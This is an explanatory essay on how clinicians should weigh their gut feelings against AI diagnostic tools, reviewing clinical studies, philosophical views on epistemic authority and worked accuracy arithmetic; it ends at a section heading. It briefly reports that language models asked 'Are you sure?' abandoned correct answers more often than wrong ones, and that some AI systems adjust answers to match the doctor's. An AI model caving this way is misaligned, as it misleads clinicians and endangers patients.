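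Many of the GPs said that a case "fits" or "does not fit". They compared the patient in front of them with what they expected of that patient or disease, and became alarmed when the two didn't match. They had often made the comparison before they began to reason. They usually noticed alarm at once but recognised reassurance only afterwards, if at all, which makes reassurance harder to question.

The GPs knew that other things could interfere with their intuition, including sympathy, dislike and guilt over past cases. One said that when he was angry with a patient, "my antennae don't work". Another had sent a man with tightness in his chest to hospital on a feeling alone, and the man turned out to have had a heart attack. The GP said he would not now care if the next four patients he referred had nothing wrong with them. Four false alarms may well be acceptable for one heart attack caught.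 But a doctor who remembers the heart attack and forgets the false alarms can't know how many there really were, and Stolper and colleagues didn't set out to measure this.

### Six serious infections among 3,369 children

The study closest to the boy's case took place in Flanders in 2004. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) covers 3,890 children who saw a GP or community paediatrician with an illness of no more than five days. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness (the "clinical impression") and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. "Unsure" counted as a yes. A serious infection was one that kept the child in hospital for at least 24 hours, such as pneumonia, meningitis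 or a kidney infection. The panel that settled the diagnoses did not know what the doctors had felt.

Doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill. Six of these children later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors' gut feelings were as follows:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling that something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| No such feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

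The likelihood ratio shows how much the feeling should change a doctor's estimate. It is the percentage of patients with the disease who have a sign, divided by the percentage of patients without the disease who have it. Doctors had the feeling about two of the six infected children (33.3%) and 44 of the 3,363 others (1.31%). This gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5, which is very high for a single sign.

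Even so, most of the children who worried their doctors were fine. Before taking the doctor's feeling into account, the odds of a serious infection were six to 3,363. Multiplying the six by 25.5 gives 153 to 3,363, or about one to 22, which is a chance of roughly 4%, the same as two children out of 46. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full and careful examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and clear instructions to the parents about when to come back. A 4% chance justifies these steps, but not treating a child as if he had meningitis.

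The absence of the feeling was much less informative than its presence. Doctors had no misgivings about four of the six infected children, and the absence of misgivings lowered the chance of a serious infection only from about 0.18% to 0.12%. It added almost nothing to what a doctor already knew from her examination.

This result depends on only six children. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of plausible values given the data, runs from 7.9 to 82. If doctors had worried about one of the six instead of two, the ratio would have been about 13; with three, it would have been about 38. The result is therefore good evidence that the feeling is informative, but how informative remains very uncertain. Doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, so hospital tests may have detected infections that would otherwise have been missed. Van den Bruel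 and colleagues reply that the feeling did about equally well among children whom doctors did not refer at first because their illness seemed mild, but that comparison rests on the same six cases.

Their data also suggest where the gut feeling came from. The odds that a doctor had it were about 36 times as high when the parents said the illness was different from any their child had had before. Convulsions, weight loss, fast breathing and a child who didn't laugh also made it more likely, but a high temperature did not. So what a doctor felt as intuition may have come partly from the parents' knowledge of their child. Together, the recorded factors explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings.

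At the Flemish rate, a doctor who saw ten apparently mild cases a week would meet about one hidden serious infection a year. That is few to learn from, but Van den Bruel and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that gut feeling depends above all on knowing what is normal, and doctors see ordinary sick children all the time. A doctor familiar with them can notice a child who is different without ever having learned what meningitis looks like in its first hours. This would also explain why the feeling so often comes without a diagnosis.

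Doctors did not always refer a child when they had a gut feeling. Of the 21 children in the study who went into hospital with a serious infection, doctors had not referred nine at the first visit, although they had a gut feeling about four of them. The doctor's working diagnosis was a viral illness in three of those four cases and an asthma attack in the other.

A formula can also use the doctor's gut feeling. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule based on four cues: that feeling, shortness of breath, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child aged 12 to 30 months. If none is present, a serious infection is very unlikely. The rule identifies 97% of children with a serious infection and correctly rules one out in 87% of those without. Such rules tend to be less accurate for new patients than for the patients used to build them. But this one uses the doctor's impression the way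 Meehl's evidence suggests it should be used, as one of several cues combined the same way every time.

### English and Latvian children

A much larger English study found far less value in gut feeling. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children with a cough and a respiratory infection. GPs and nurse practitioners recorded a gut feeling that something was wrong for 20% of them. Within 30 days, 1.8% of those children went into hospital, compared with 0.7% of the others, so the odds were about two and a half times as high after a gut feeling.

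Turnbull and colleagues then adjusted for age, temperature, vomiting, wheezing and so on, in effect comparing children who were alike in these respects. The odds ratio for a gut feeling fell from 2.47 to 1.11 (interval 0.65 to 1.89), so they had no evidence that the feeling added anything. Most of the drop came from adjusting for two signs, wheezing and recession (the skin between or below the ribs sucking in with each breath).

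Children who worried the clinicians did go into hospital more often, so the adjusted figure doesn't mean that the clinicians' feelings were wrong. But the worry seems to have summed up signs that they had already written down. How much this matters for clinical AI depends on what data the AI has. Unease that comes from the way a child's chest moves would add nothing to a system that already has that sign, but might add a good deal to one that has only five measurements.

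The English clinicians were also answering a broader question. They reported a gut feeling about one child in five, which hardly fits the sudden alarm that Stolper's GPs described, and Turnbull and colleagues think many of them meant that the child was significantly ill. So Turnbull and colleagues also looked at 242 children whom clinicians had rated as mildly ill but still had a gut feeling about, a group much more like the Flemish 46. The odds ratio was 1.26, with an interval from 0.38 to 4.13. This is fairly weak evidence against an effect as large as the Flemish one, because fewer than 1% of all the children in the study went into hospital, and at that rate only about two of the 242 would have done so. The illnesses also differed. Pneumonia accounted for more than half of the Flemish serious infections but only 1% of the English discharge diagnoses, among which bronchiolitis and wheezing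 illnesses were common.

Treatment may have made clinicians' gut feelings seem less accurate than they were. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about and to 26% of the rest. If the drugs kept some sick children out of hospital, some correct gut feelings would have looked wrong. Turnbull and colleagues doubt that this happened often, because other research suggests that antibiotics do little to prevent admissions for such infections.

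Reassurance was the more informative of doctors' gut feelings in one study. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) covers 162 feverish children in the emergency department of a children's hospital in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors felt reassured about 44 of 115 children without such an infection (38%) and about two of the 46 with one (4%). Reassurance was therefore 8.8 times as common in children without a serious infection (interval 2.2 to 34.8).

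The doctors felt alarm about 23 of the 46 infected children and 19 of the 116 others, a likelihood ratio of 3.1. Urbane and colleagues write that alarm was not significantly predictive. Their own interval of 1.9 to 5.1 contradicts this, because it excludes 1, the ratio for a feeling that carries no information. They may have meant, reasonably, that alarm was too weak to settle the question by itself. It raised the chance of a serious infection from 28% to 55%. In 21 of the 23 correct alarms, the doctor had also recorded a recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or shortness of breath, so few of them were purely intuitive.

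The same feeling in a doctor can indicate very different risks in different settings. Two of the 46 children in Riga whose doctors felt reassured had a serious infection, as did two of the 46 apparently mild cases in Flanders whose doctors felt alarmed. The risk was about 4% whether an emergency doctor felt reassured or a GP felt alarmed, because serious infection was so much more common among the children in the hospital. A doctor who moves from one setting to the other has to relearn how much risk her feelings indicate.

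The Riga figures come from only 11% of the eligible children who attended on the study days. The study also excluded children whom staff had sorted into the least urgent group, about whom doctors would probably have felt reassured most often.

### Cancer, and the effect of experience

GPs' suspicions of cancer are also informative. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, combined four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times as high when the GP had recorded a gut feeling (pooled odds ratio 4.24, interval 2.26 to 7.94). In the Norwegian study, 58 of 1,515 patients with a recorded gut feeling had cancer (3.8%), compared with 24 of 3,854 without one (0.6%).

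The four results varied widely, mainly because of a Danish study with an odds ratio of only 1.94. Its patients were already on a special pathway for people with worrying but vague symptoms, so their GPs had suspected something in every case and the feeling added less information. Without that study, the pooled odds ratio rises to 5.43, and the remaining three results are similar.

Part of the association may arise because GPs investigate more often when they have the feeling. In the Norwegian study, they investigated about 90% of the patients they suspected of having cancer and about 31% of the others. Doctors find more cancers when they investigate more patients, and a cancer that nobody suspected may be diagnosed only after the study has ended. The true ratio could therefore be lower than the pooled one, though only a large number of missed cancers would remove the difference entirely.

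The evidence is mixed on whether gut feelings become more accurate with experience. In a Dutch study of patients whom GPs referred because of a gut feeling, 43% had cancer if the GP had more than 15 years' experience and 26% if the GP had less. In Riga, the likelihood ratio for alarm was 4.9 among qualified paediatricians and 2.4 among trainees, but the numbers were small and the intervals overlap. In Flanders, experienced doctors had gut feelings less often than their juniors, and the feelings were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that senior doctors had learned to recognise consciously what used to only make them uneasy. In England, experienced clinicians had gut feelings more often, but Turnbull and colleagues stress that they were not necessarily more accurate. They attribute this to feedback, as Kahneman and Klein would. A doctor who sees children for many years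 without finding out what happened to them may learn less than a doctor with far less experience who always finds out.

### Doctors against algorithms

Unlike these studies, *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024) compared clinicians' feelings with a computer's predictions for the same patients, in the emergency department of an American teaching hospital. Gestalt is a clinician's overall estimate, made without a scoring rule. Within 15 minutes of a critically ill adult's arrival, the senior doctor rated the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100. The researchers left out patients whose diagnosis was obvious. They collected 2,484 estimates from 59 doctors, and 11% of the patients left hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis.

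The researchers compared the methods by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The doctors scored 0.90. Four standard scores, which add up points for findings such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure, reached only 0.66 or 0.67. A simple model trained on the hospital's own data reached 0.84. Waiting for an hour of data made no real difference.

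The doctors had an advantage that the figures don't show, because the correct answer in this study was the diagnosis at discharge, which doctors also made. If the emergency doctor suspected sepsis in the first 15 minutes, she probably ordered tests for it, started treatment and recorded her suspicion in notes that the doctors making the final diagnosis could read. Sepsis also has no single conclusive test, so early opinions can influence the final diagnosis. Some of the gap between 0.90 and 0.84 may therefore reflect doctors agreeing with each other, but this is unlikely to explain the much larger gap between the doctors and the four standard scores.

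In an older Dutch study, a model predicted deaths better than doctors did. Van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, trained the model on 1,244 emergency patients with sepsis and tested it on another 100, of whom 13 died within 31 days. The model's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.74 for four hospital doctors. It predicted 92% of the deaths and the doctors 72%, with about the same rate of false alarms. The outcome was indisputable because a patient's death doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion.

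But the Dutch doctors judged from laboratory results and clinical data in a mock health record and never saw the patients, so they had no information that the model lacked and couldn't tell how ill someone looked. The test set was also very small, and the difference in AUC between the model and some of the doctors could have been due to chance. The doctors agreed with one another only moderately, which is the inconsistency that gave Goldberg's formulas their advantage.

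The two studies fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well. An emergency doctor who suspects sepsis has the patient in front of her and often gets test results within hours. A doctor who predicts death within a month has weaker signs to work from and may never learn whether she was right. But access to the bedside could explain the contrast just as well, because the American doctors had it and the Dutch doctors didn't. Both teams also used models that were small even at the time of publication, so their results don't show how a clinician's judgement in 2026 would compare with a system trained on far more patients.

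## How to weigh a clinician's judgement against an AI's answer

A doctor's unease about a child can be informative and still be a poor reason to overrule the software, because the software's rating is informative too. When the two conflict, she can follow the rating, follow her feeling or combine them. Philosophers disagree about how an AI's answer should count alongside a clinician's own reasons. Much depends on how often the doctor and the software are each right, and on whether they make mistakes with the same patients.

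### Whether the AI's answer replaces the clinician's reasons

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued in the 1980s that when people accept an authority, its instructions replace their own reasons for acting instead of being added to them. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. If a doctor recognises that a specialist is more likely than she is to be right about a scan, the specialist's opinion replaces her own reasons for what she believes about it. Philosophers call this pre-emption. A doctor who gave the fever software this kind of authority would accept the low rating and set her unease aside, instead of counting that unease against the rating.

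The main argument for pre-emption is based on track records. Suppose the doctor follows the specialist except when her own reasons seem strong enough. Each exception replaces the more reliable person's answer with the less reliable person's, so over many scans she would do better to make no exceptions.

Critics, including Jennifer Lackey, reply that a rational person goes by all her evidence. The specialist's opinion may outweigh the doctor's reasons without cancelling them. A doctor who had set her own reasons aside could not notice that an opinion was absurd, for instance if the report described a kidney as healthy when a surgeon had removed it years ago. The track-record argument also rests on the assumption that her judgement is no better than usual when she departs from the specialist. If she departs mostly when the specialist is wrong, doing so improves her record. Whether clinicians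 can depart from an AI mostly when it is wrong is an empirical question.

Some writers on medical AI come close to pre-emption. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) report that the philosophers Bjerring and Busch think a practitioner with a superior AI ought, as far as knowledge is concerned, to match her verdict to its output. Her know-how may excuse a departure, but she has to justify it. Pozzi and colleagues object that this treats a trained clinical eye as subordinate from the start, and that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. The second objection weakens as AI improves, but the first does not, because an AI's output usually needs weighing against further evidence about the patient, which pre-emption forbids.

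Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, also deny that an AI is an authority in medicine. In their view, doctors' authority comes from a scientific method that looks for causes, whereas an AI finds correlations, however accurate, and is therefore one of the doctor's tools. This distinction matters most when the AI's answer will change how doctors treat people. Suppose hospitals admit every feverish toddler with a very fast pulse and treat them at once, so that nearly all recover. A model trained on the outcomes could predict that children with a very fast pulse will do well, and a doctor who sent them home because of that prediction would take away the care that had made them safe. A dermatologist who only wants to know whether a mole is malignant has less need to understand causes, because a correlation that holds up in new patients is enough.

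Funer (2022) argues in *The Deception of Certainty* that expertise enables a doctor to give advice, but that she is entitled to give it only if she can explain her reasoning to the patient. If the software's rating had replaced the doctor's own reasons, she would have none to offer the boy's parents.

### A second opinion without reasons

If the AI is not an authority, it might be a peer, an adviser about as competent and well informed as the clinician. On the equal-weight view of disagreement, someone who learns that a peer has reached a different conclusion from the same evidence should give that conclusion as much weight as her own, and so become less sure of her own.

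Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, consider a case, recounted by Pozzi and colleagues, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same lesion differently with about the same confidence. Without knowing how the algorithm reached its result, the dermatologist cannot easily tell how much weight to give it. Grote and Berens think that deferring to the algorithm would be reasonable, since its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts. That is a good reason to expect the algorithm to make fewer random errors than one dermatologist, but it will also have learned any mistakes that the experts share.

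Clinicians disagree about how an AI's opinion ranks against a colleague's. In the 2025 interview study *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some compared the AI's second opinion to a more expert colleague's, some to a peer's and some to a less expert colleague's. Medical students are less divided. Of the 833 who answered a 2022 survey, *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% thought a doctor's judgement should prevail over a well-tested and accurate AI's, and 8.4% thought the AI's should prevail.

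Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, deny that an AI can be a peer. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more tests. An AI doesn't give the kind of reasons a colleague would, so the doctor can neither confirm its diagnosis nor fully explain why she rejects it. Kempt and Nagel compare her to a doctor whose colleague offers a conflicting diagnosis and dies before they can discuss it. They think she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, however good his record, because he can no longer take responsibility for it.

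Comparing the AI to a colleague who can't be questioned shows that the clinician must answer for the decision herself, but not that she should ignore the colleague's opinion. If he was right nine times out of ten, she has good reason to doubt her own diagnosis when his differs, even if no one can now ask him to explain it.

Their claim that a machine does not respond to reasons also fits the diagnostic systems of 2021 better than today's chatbots. A doctor can argue with a large language model, and it may change its answer, but that is a poor substitute for a colleague's second thoughts. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) cites a test in which ten such models were asked "Are you sure?" without being given new clinical information. They changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

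Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor may go ahead if the AI's diagnosis confirms hers but must consult another doctor if it contradicts hers. In a shorter piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they concede that a doctor could defeat the purpose by looking at the AI's diagnosis first and fitting her own to it.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs justifying just as disagreement does. A doctor and an AI may reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. But if agreement required the same scrutiny as disagreement, a second doctor would have to look at every patient, and the AI would save no time.

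When a clinician and an AI are both wrong, the clinician may not notice the error. In the 2020 study *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, dermatologists classified pictures of skin lesions and then saw an AI's answer. Both were wrong in 8% of cases. In those cases, the dermatologists kept their wrong answer 99% of the time, as might be expected when nothing had prompted them to look again.

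### What the two disagree about

Pozzi and colleagues doubt that a single rule can cover every disagreement between a clinician and an AI, because the two can disagree about different things. In their hypothetical case, a 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give none and monitor the patient closely.

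Dr Parker and the AI may be relying on different evidence. She can see that the patient is stable and has heard their worries about bleeding, while the AI may have little more than the scan. Or they may have the same facts but weigh the earlier bleed differently. The conflict may also be about values, since both plans are cautious, one about the clot and the other about a haemorrhage.

It helps to know why Dr Parker and the AI disagree. If the AI lacks a fact, Dr Parker should ask how much that fact would change the recommendation. If they weigh the facts differently, the outcomes of similar patients may show which is nearer the truth. But if they disagree about which risk to run, accuracy figures can't settle the question, and the patient should have a say. *A Relational Framework* advises clinicians to begin by checking the AI's inputs, its intended use and any features it may have missed,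 and to seek another method or opinion when the stakes justify one. Dr Parker may not have time for another opinion, because a clot that needs treatment must be treated promptly. Another doctor might also recommend a third treatment.

Pozzi and colleagues suggest that she might compromise on a short course of blood thinners. This makes sense if the AI's recommendation has given her reason to think the clot is more dangerous than she had thought. But a compromise isn't safer merely because it lies between two opinions. If the patient needs no treatment, even a short course risks a bleed without any benefit.

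They conclude that clinicians should have no standard protocol for disagreements. That leaves Dr Parker with little guidance on when to change her mind. Pozzi and colleagues make much the same complaint about guidelines on overruling. When the question has a yes-or-no answer, arithmetic can provide some of the missing guidance.

### How often the AI is wrong when the two disagree

Suppose a clinician and an AI each judge whether 1,000 patients have a disease, and the clinician is right about 800 of them and the AI about 900. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the clinician is as likely to be right about a patient the AI gets wrong as about any other.

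The AI is wrong about 100 patients, and the clinician is right about 80 of them. She is wrong about 200, and the AI is right about 180 of those. They therefore disagree about 260 patients, and the AI is wrong about 80 of them, or 31%. If she sides with herself in every disagreement, she will be wrong about 180 of these patients and right about only 80.

The table adds a more accurate AI and an AI that tends to be wrong about the same patients as the clinician. She is right about 800 patients throughout.

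| | AI right in 90%, independent errors | AI right in 98%, independent errors | AI right in 90%, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 784 | 780 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 196 | 120 |
| Only the clinician right | 80 | 16 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| AI wrong, as a share of disagreements | 31% | 8% | 14% |

When the AI is 98% accurate, the clinician is still right about 80% of the patients it gets wrong, but there are so few of these patients that the AI is wrong in only 8% of disagreements. When the two tend to make mistakes on the same patients, the clinician catches only 20 of the AI's 100 mistakes.

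Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. Suppose a clinician is right about 80% of 1,000 patients and an AI is right about 90%. If their errors are independent, they agree about 740 patients and are right about 720 of those, or 97%. If they share 80 errors, they agree about 860 and are right about 780, or 91%, which is hardly better than the AI's 90% on its own. So if they both go wrong on the same patients, the clinician learns very little from their agreement about whether the AI is right.

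There is some reason to expect clinicians and AI to make different mistakes. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) describes clinicians' errors as specific to each clinician and an AI's as systematic, affecting whole groups of patients wherever hospitals use the same model. Another 2026 study, *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, measured how closely evaluators matched in which nail disorders they got right, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The score was 0.51 among dermatologists, 0.63 among AI algorithms, and −0.08 between dermatologists and AI. These figures suggest that a dermatologist would be a better check on an AI than a second AI would. But the interval around the last figure runs from −0.58 to 0.43, so the study doesn't rule out considerable overlap between dermatologists' mistakes and AI's.

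In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) draw the lesson for developers that a less accurate AI may be the better adviser if it is strong where the expert is weak, because advice can improve an expert's judgement only where it contradicts it. An AI might be right about only 850 of the 1,000 patients but share just ten errors with the clinician. At least one of them would then be right about 990 patients, compared with 920 for the 90% AI, which shares 80 errors with her. She would benefit only if she could tell when to listen to the less accurate AI. It would also contradict her often, and Wolczynski and colleagues count against an AI the time that experts spend on contradictory advice.

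### When overruling pays

A clinician can do better than the AI alone only by overruling it selectively. With the 90% AI and independent errors, they disagree about 260 patients. The AI is wrong about 80 of them and right about 180, so she should overrule it only for the 80. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she does better than the AI alone only if she is more than 2.25 times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. With shared errors, she must be more than six times as likely, and with the 98% AI, more than 12 times.

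The clinician's confidence can help if it is higher when she is right. Suppose she feels sure about 400 of the 1,000 patients and is right on 95% of them, and is right on 70% of the other 600, so she is still right on 800 overall. The AI is right on 90% of each group, and its errors are independent of hers. Among the patients she is sure about, she and the AI disagree on 56, and she is right on 38 of those. Among the rest, they disagree on 204, and she is right on only 42. If she overrules the AI only when she is sure, the two get 920 patients right, 20 more than the AI alone.

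A clinician can also be justified in overruling the AI when they have information it lacks, such as that the patient has no spleen. Re-examining the same five measurements the AI used is seldom enough reason to overrule it.

We can test Kempt and Nagel's rule with the same sums. Suppose a second doctor, also right 80% of the time, settles the 260 disagreements with the 90% AI. If her errors are independent of everyone else's, she gets 208 of them right, and the total rises to 928. But doctors learn from the same textbooks, so their errors may overlap. If she repeats half of the first doctor's errors, the total is only 880, and patients would be better off if both doctors followed the AI. With the 98% AI, the rule yields about 954 correct answers even when all errors are independent, compared with 980 for the AI alone. The rule does keep responsibility with people, which was Kempt and Nagel's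 main aim, but it sacrifices more accuracy as the AI improves.

### The risk for the feverish boy

The percentage of right answers is a poor guide when a disease is rare. If 2% of feverish children have a serious infection, a program that rated every child as free of one would be right 98% of the time but miss every serious infection. The doctor needs likelihood ratios to assess the boy. The numbers that follow are also invented.

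Before anyone rates or examines the patient, the chance of a serious infection is 2%, or odds of 2 to 98. A low rating from the software has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. Multiplying the odds by 0.2 gives 0.4 to 98, a risk of about 0.4%. If the clinician's gut feeling has a likelihood ratio of 10, multiplying again gives odds of 4 to 98, a risk of 3.9%.

She may multiply the odds by 10 only if, among children the software rates as low risk, the feeling is ten times as common in those who are infected as in those who are not. If her unease came from the boy's pulse and breathing rate, the rating would already reflect most of it, much as the recorded signs accounted for gut feeling in the English study of coughing children. If her feeling only doubles the odds, they become 0.8 to 98, and the risk is 0.8%.

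Averaging the two opinions gives a different answer. The 2022 paper *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model", one version of which adds the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescales the result. On her gut feeling alone, the doctor would put the boy's risk at about 17%. Averaging that with the AI's 0.4% gives nearly 9%, more than twice the 3.9% she gets by multiplying. Averaging makes sense when two people have made rough estimates from the same evidence, because their random errors partly cancel, but it wastes some of the evidence when each person has different evidence.

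GPs seem to roughly average their own judgement with an algorithm's. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave GPs descriptions of hypothetical patients who might have cancer, together with the estimate from a validated risk calculator. On average, the GPs gave the calculator's estimate the same weight as their own judgement, and they did not discount it much more when the two conflicted. Averaging is reasonable if GP and calculator are about equally accurate, but not if one is much more accurate.

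Whether a risk of 3.9% is high enough to act on depends on how much harm each mistake would do. The American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out a rule for this in 1975. Let B be the benefit of acting when the patient has the disease, and C the harm of acting when the patient does not. A doctor should act if the probability of disease is greater than C ÷ (B + C).

Suppose a blood test and a few hours of observation would do 99 times as much good for an infected child as they would do harm to a healthy one. The threshold for testing is then a 1% risk of infection, so the doctor should test the boy if his risk is 3.9%, but not if it is 0.8%. Admission for intravenous antibiotics does more harm to a healthy child, so suppose its benefit is only 19 times its harm. The threshold for admission is then 5%, and the doctor should not admit the boy at a risk of 3.9%.

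She can therefore order the blood test without believing that the software is wrong. At a risk of 3.9%, he almost certainly has no serious infection. Her gut feeling only has to raise the risk above the threshold for a cheap and fairly harmless precaution, which is much easier than showing that the AI made a mistake.

### What disagreement meant for 1,571 skin lesions

*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) compared dermatologists' diagnoses with an AI's. Between 2021 and 2023, dermatologists at eight German university hospitals examined lesions they suspected of being melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and recorded a diagnosis. Doctors then removed every lesion, and pathologists determined what it was. The AI classified photographs of the same lesions.

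The researchers used one hospital's data to set the AI's cut-off and the other seven hospitals' data for the comparison. Of 653 melanomas, the AI detected 602 and the dermatologists 479. Of 918 other lesions, the dermatologists correctly classified 760 and the AI 618. The paper also gives the number that at least one of them got right, and from these totals one can work out what each combination of answers meant:

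| Dermatologist | AI | Lesions | Melanomas among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Melanoma | 543 | 458 (84%) |
| Not melanoma | Melanoma | 359 | 144 (40%) |
| Melanoma | Not melanoma | 94 | 21 (22%) |
| Not melanoma | Not melanoma | 575 | 30 (5%) |

The dermatologists and the AI disagreed about 453 lesions, and the AI was wrong about 236 of them, or 52%. A dermatologist who wanted only to be right as often as possible should therefore have kept her own diagnosis. But if doctors had removed only the lesions that dermatologists diagnosed as melanoma, they would have left 144 melanomas that the AI detected, and few people would accept that to spare patients 215 operations on lesions that weren't melanoma.

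A clinician has less reason to defer to the AI when it gives an all-clear than when it raises an alarm. Of the lesions that the AI classified as harmless and the dermatologist did not, 22% were melanomas, which is far too many to leave alone. The boy's doctor is in the same position, because she suspects a problem and the software has given an all-clear.

The dermatologists and the AI often missed the same melanomas, presumably because some are hard for anyone to recognise. The dermatologists detected 21 (41%) of the 51 melanomas that the AI missed, but would have detected about 37 if their errors had been independent of the AI's. All of these lesions had already worried a dermatologist, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary moles.

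The dermatologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Heinlein and colleagues compared them with the AI on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas detected and the share of other lesions correctly classified. The dermatologists did better than the AI only when they were most confident, scoring 0.899 against its 0.820. At the next confidence level down the two were almost equal, and below that the AI was clearly ahead.

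This gives some support for overruling an AI when the clinician is sure, but mainly when the AI has flagged disease. Even at their most confident, the dermatologists missed 12% of the melanomas, twice the AI's rate, and their advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. When they were most confident that a lesion was not melanoma, it turned out to be melanoma about one time in six.

The AI's confidence was also a useful guide. When it was highest, the AI missed none of 137 melanomas. When it was lowest, the AI's balanced accuracy was 0.526, little better than guessing, while the dermatologists' was 0.624. A dermatologist who could see these confidence ratings would have had good reason to rely more on her own judgement when the AI's rating was low.

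### Whether clinician and AI together beat the better of the two

Heinlein and colleagues point out that dermatologists and AI could do better together than either alone. But the dermatologists made their diagnoses without the AI's advice, so the study doesn't show how they would have used it. In the 2020 experiment with pictures of lesions, dermatologists who saw the AI's answer switched to it in 46% of the cases where only the AI was right, and kept their own wrong answer in the rest.

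Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each reported the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The researchers measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare very different tasks. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39).

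When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answers.

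Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision. If people tend to stick with their own answers whatever the task, the habit does little harm when they are more accurate than the AI and a lot when they are less accurate. But this can't fully explain the bird result, because accuracy could rise from 81% to 90% only if people accepted more good advice than bad.

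The experiments behind these averages differed greatly, and their participants included students and online workers as well as doctors. The 2022 study *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* is more relevant. In it, GPs decided whether to refer patients for suspected cancer before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate, and the share of appropriate decisions rose from 63% to 68%. The algorithm helped the GPs, but the figures don't show whether they did better than they would have by always following it.

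Two randomised trials of GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, did test the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues had 50 doctors work through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), many of the same researchers asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

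So the doctors in the later trial made better use of the AI, but neither trial shows that doctors improved on its answers. They had little chance to, because they worked from the same written cases as the AI and couldn't see how a patient looked or moved. The trials therefore don't test the kind of unease the boy's doctor felt. They do suggest that a doctor who has only the same written facts as a stronger AI will seldom gain by overruling it.

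## Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer

The boy's doctor can use her own judgement to check the fever software only if she would have reached that judgement without it. If she read the low rating before examining him, it may have influenced what she looked for and what she concluded, so her agreement with it is weak evidence that it is right. The obvious remedy is for her to decide before seeing the rating, but experiments with this have had mixed results. They have also exposed another problem, which is that some AI systems adjust their answers to the doctor's.

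### How an answer affects the judgement that follows

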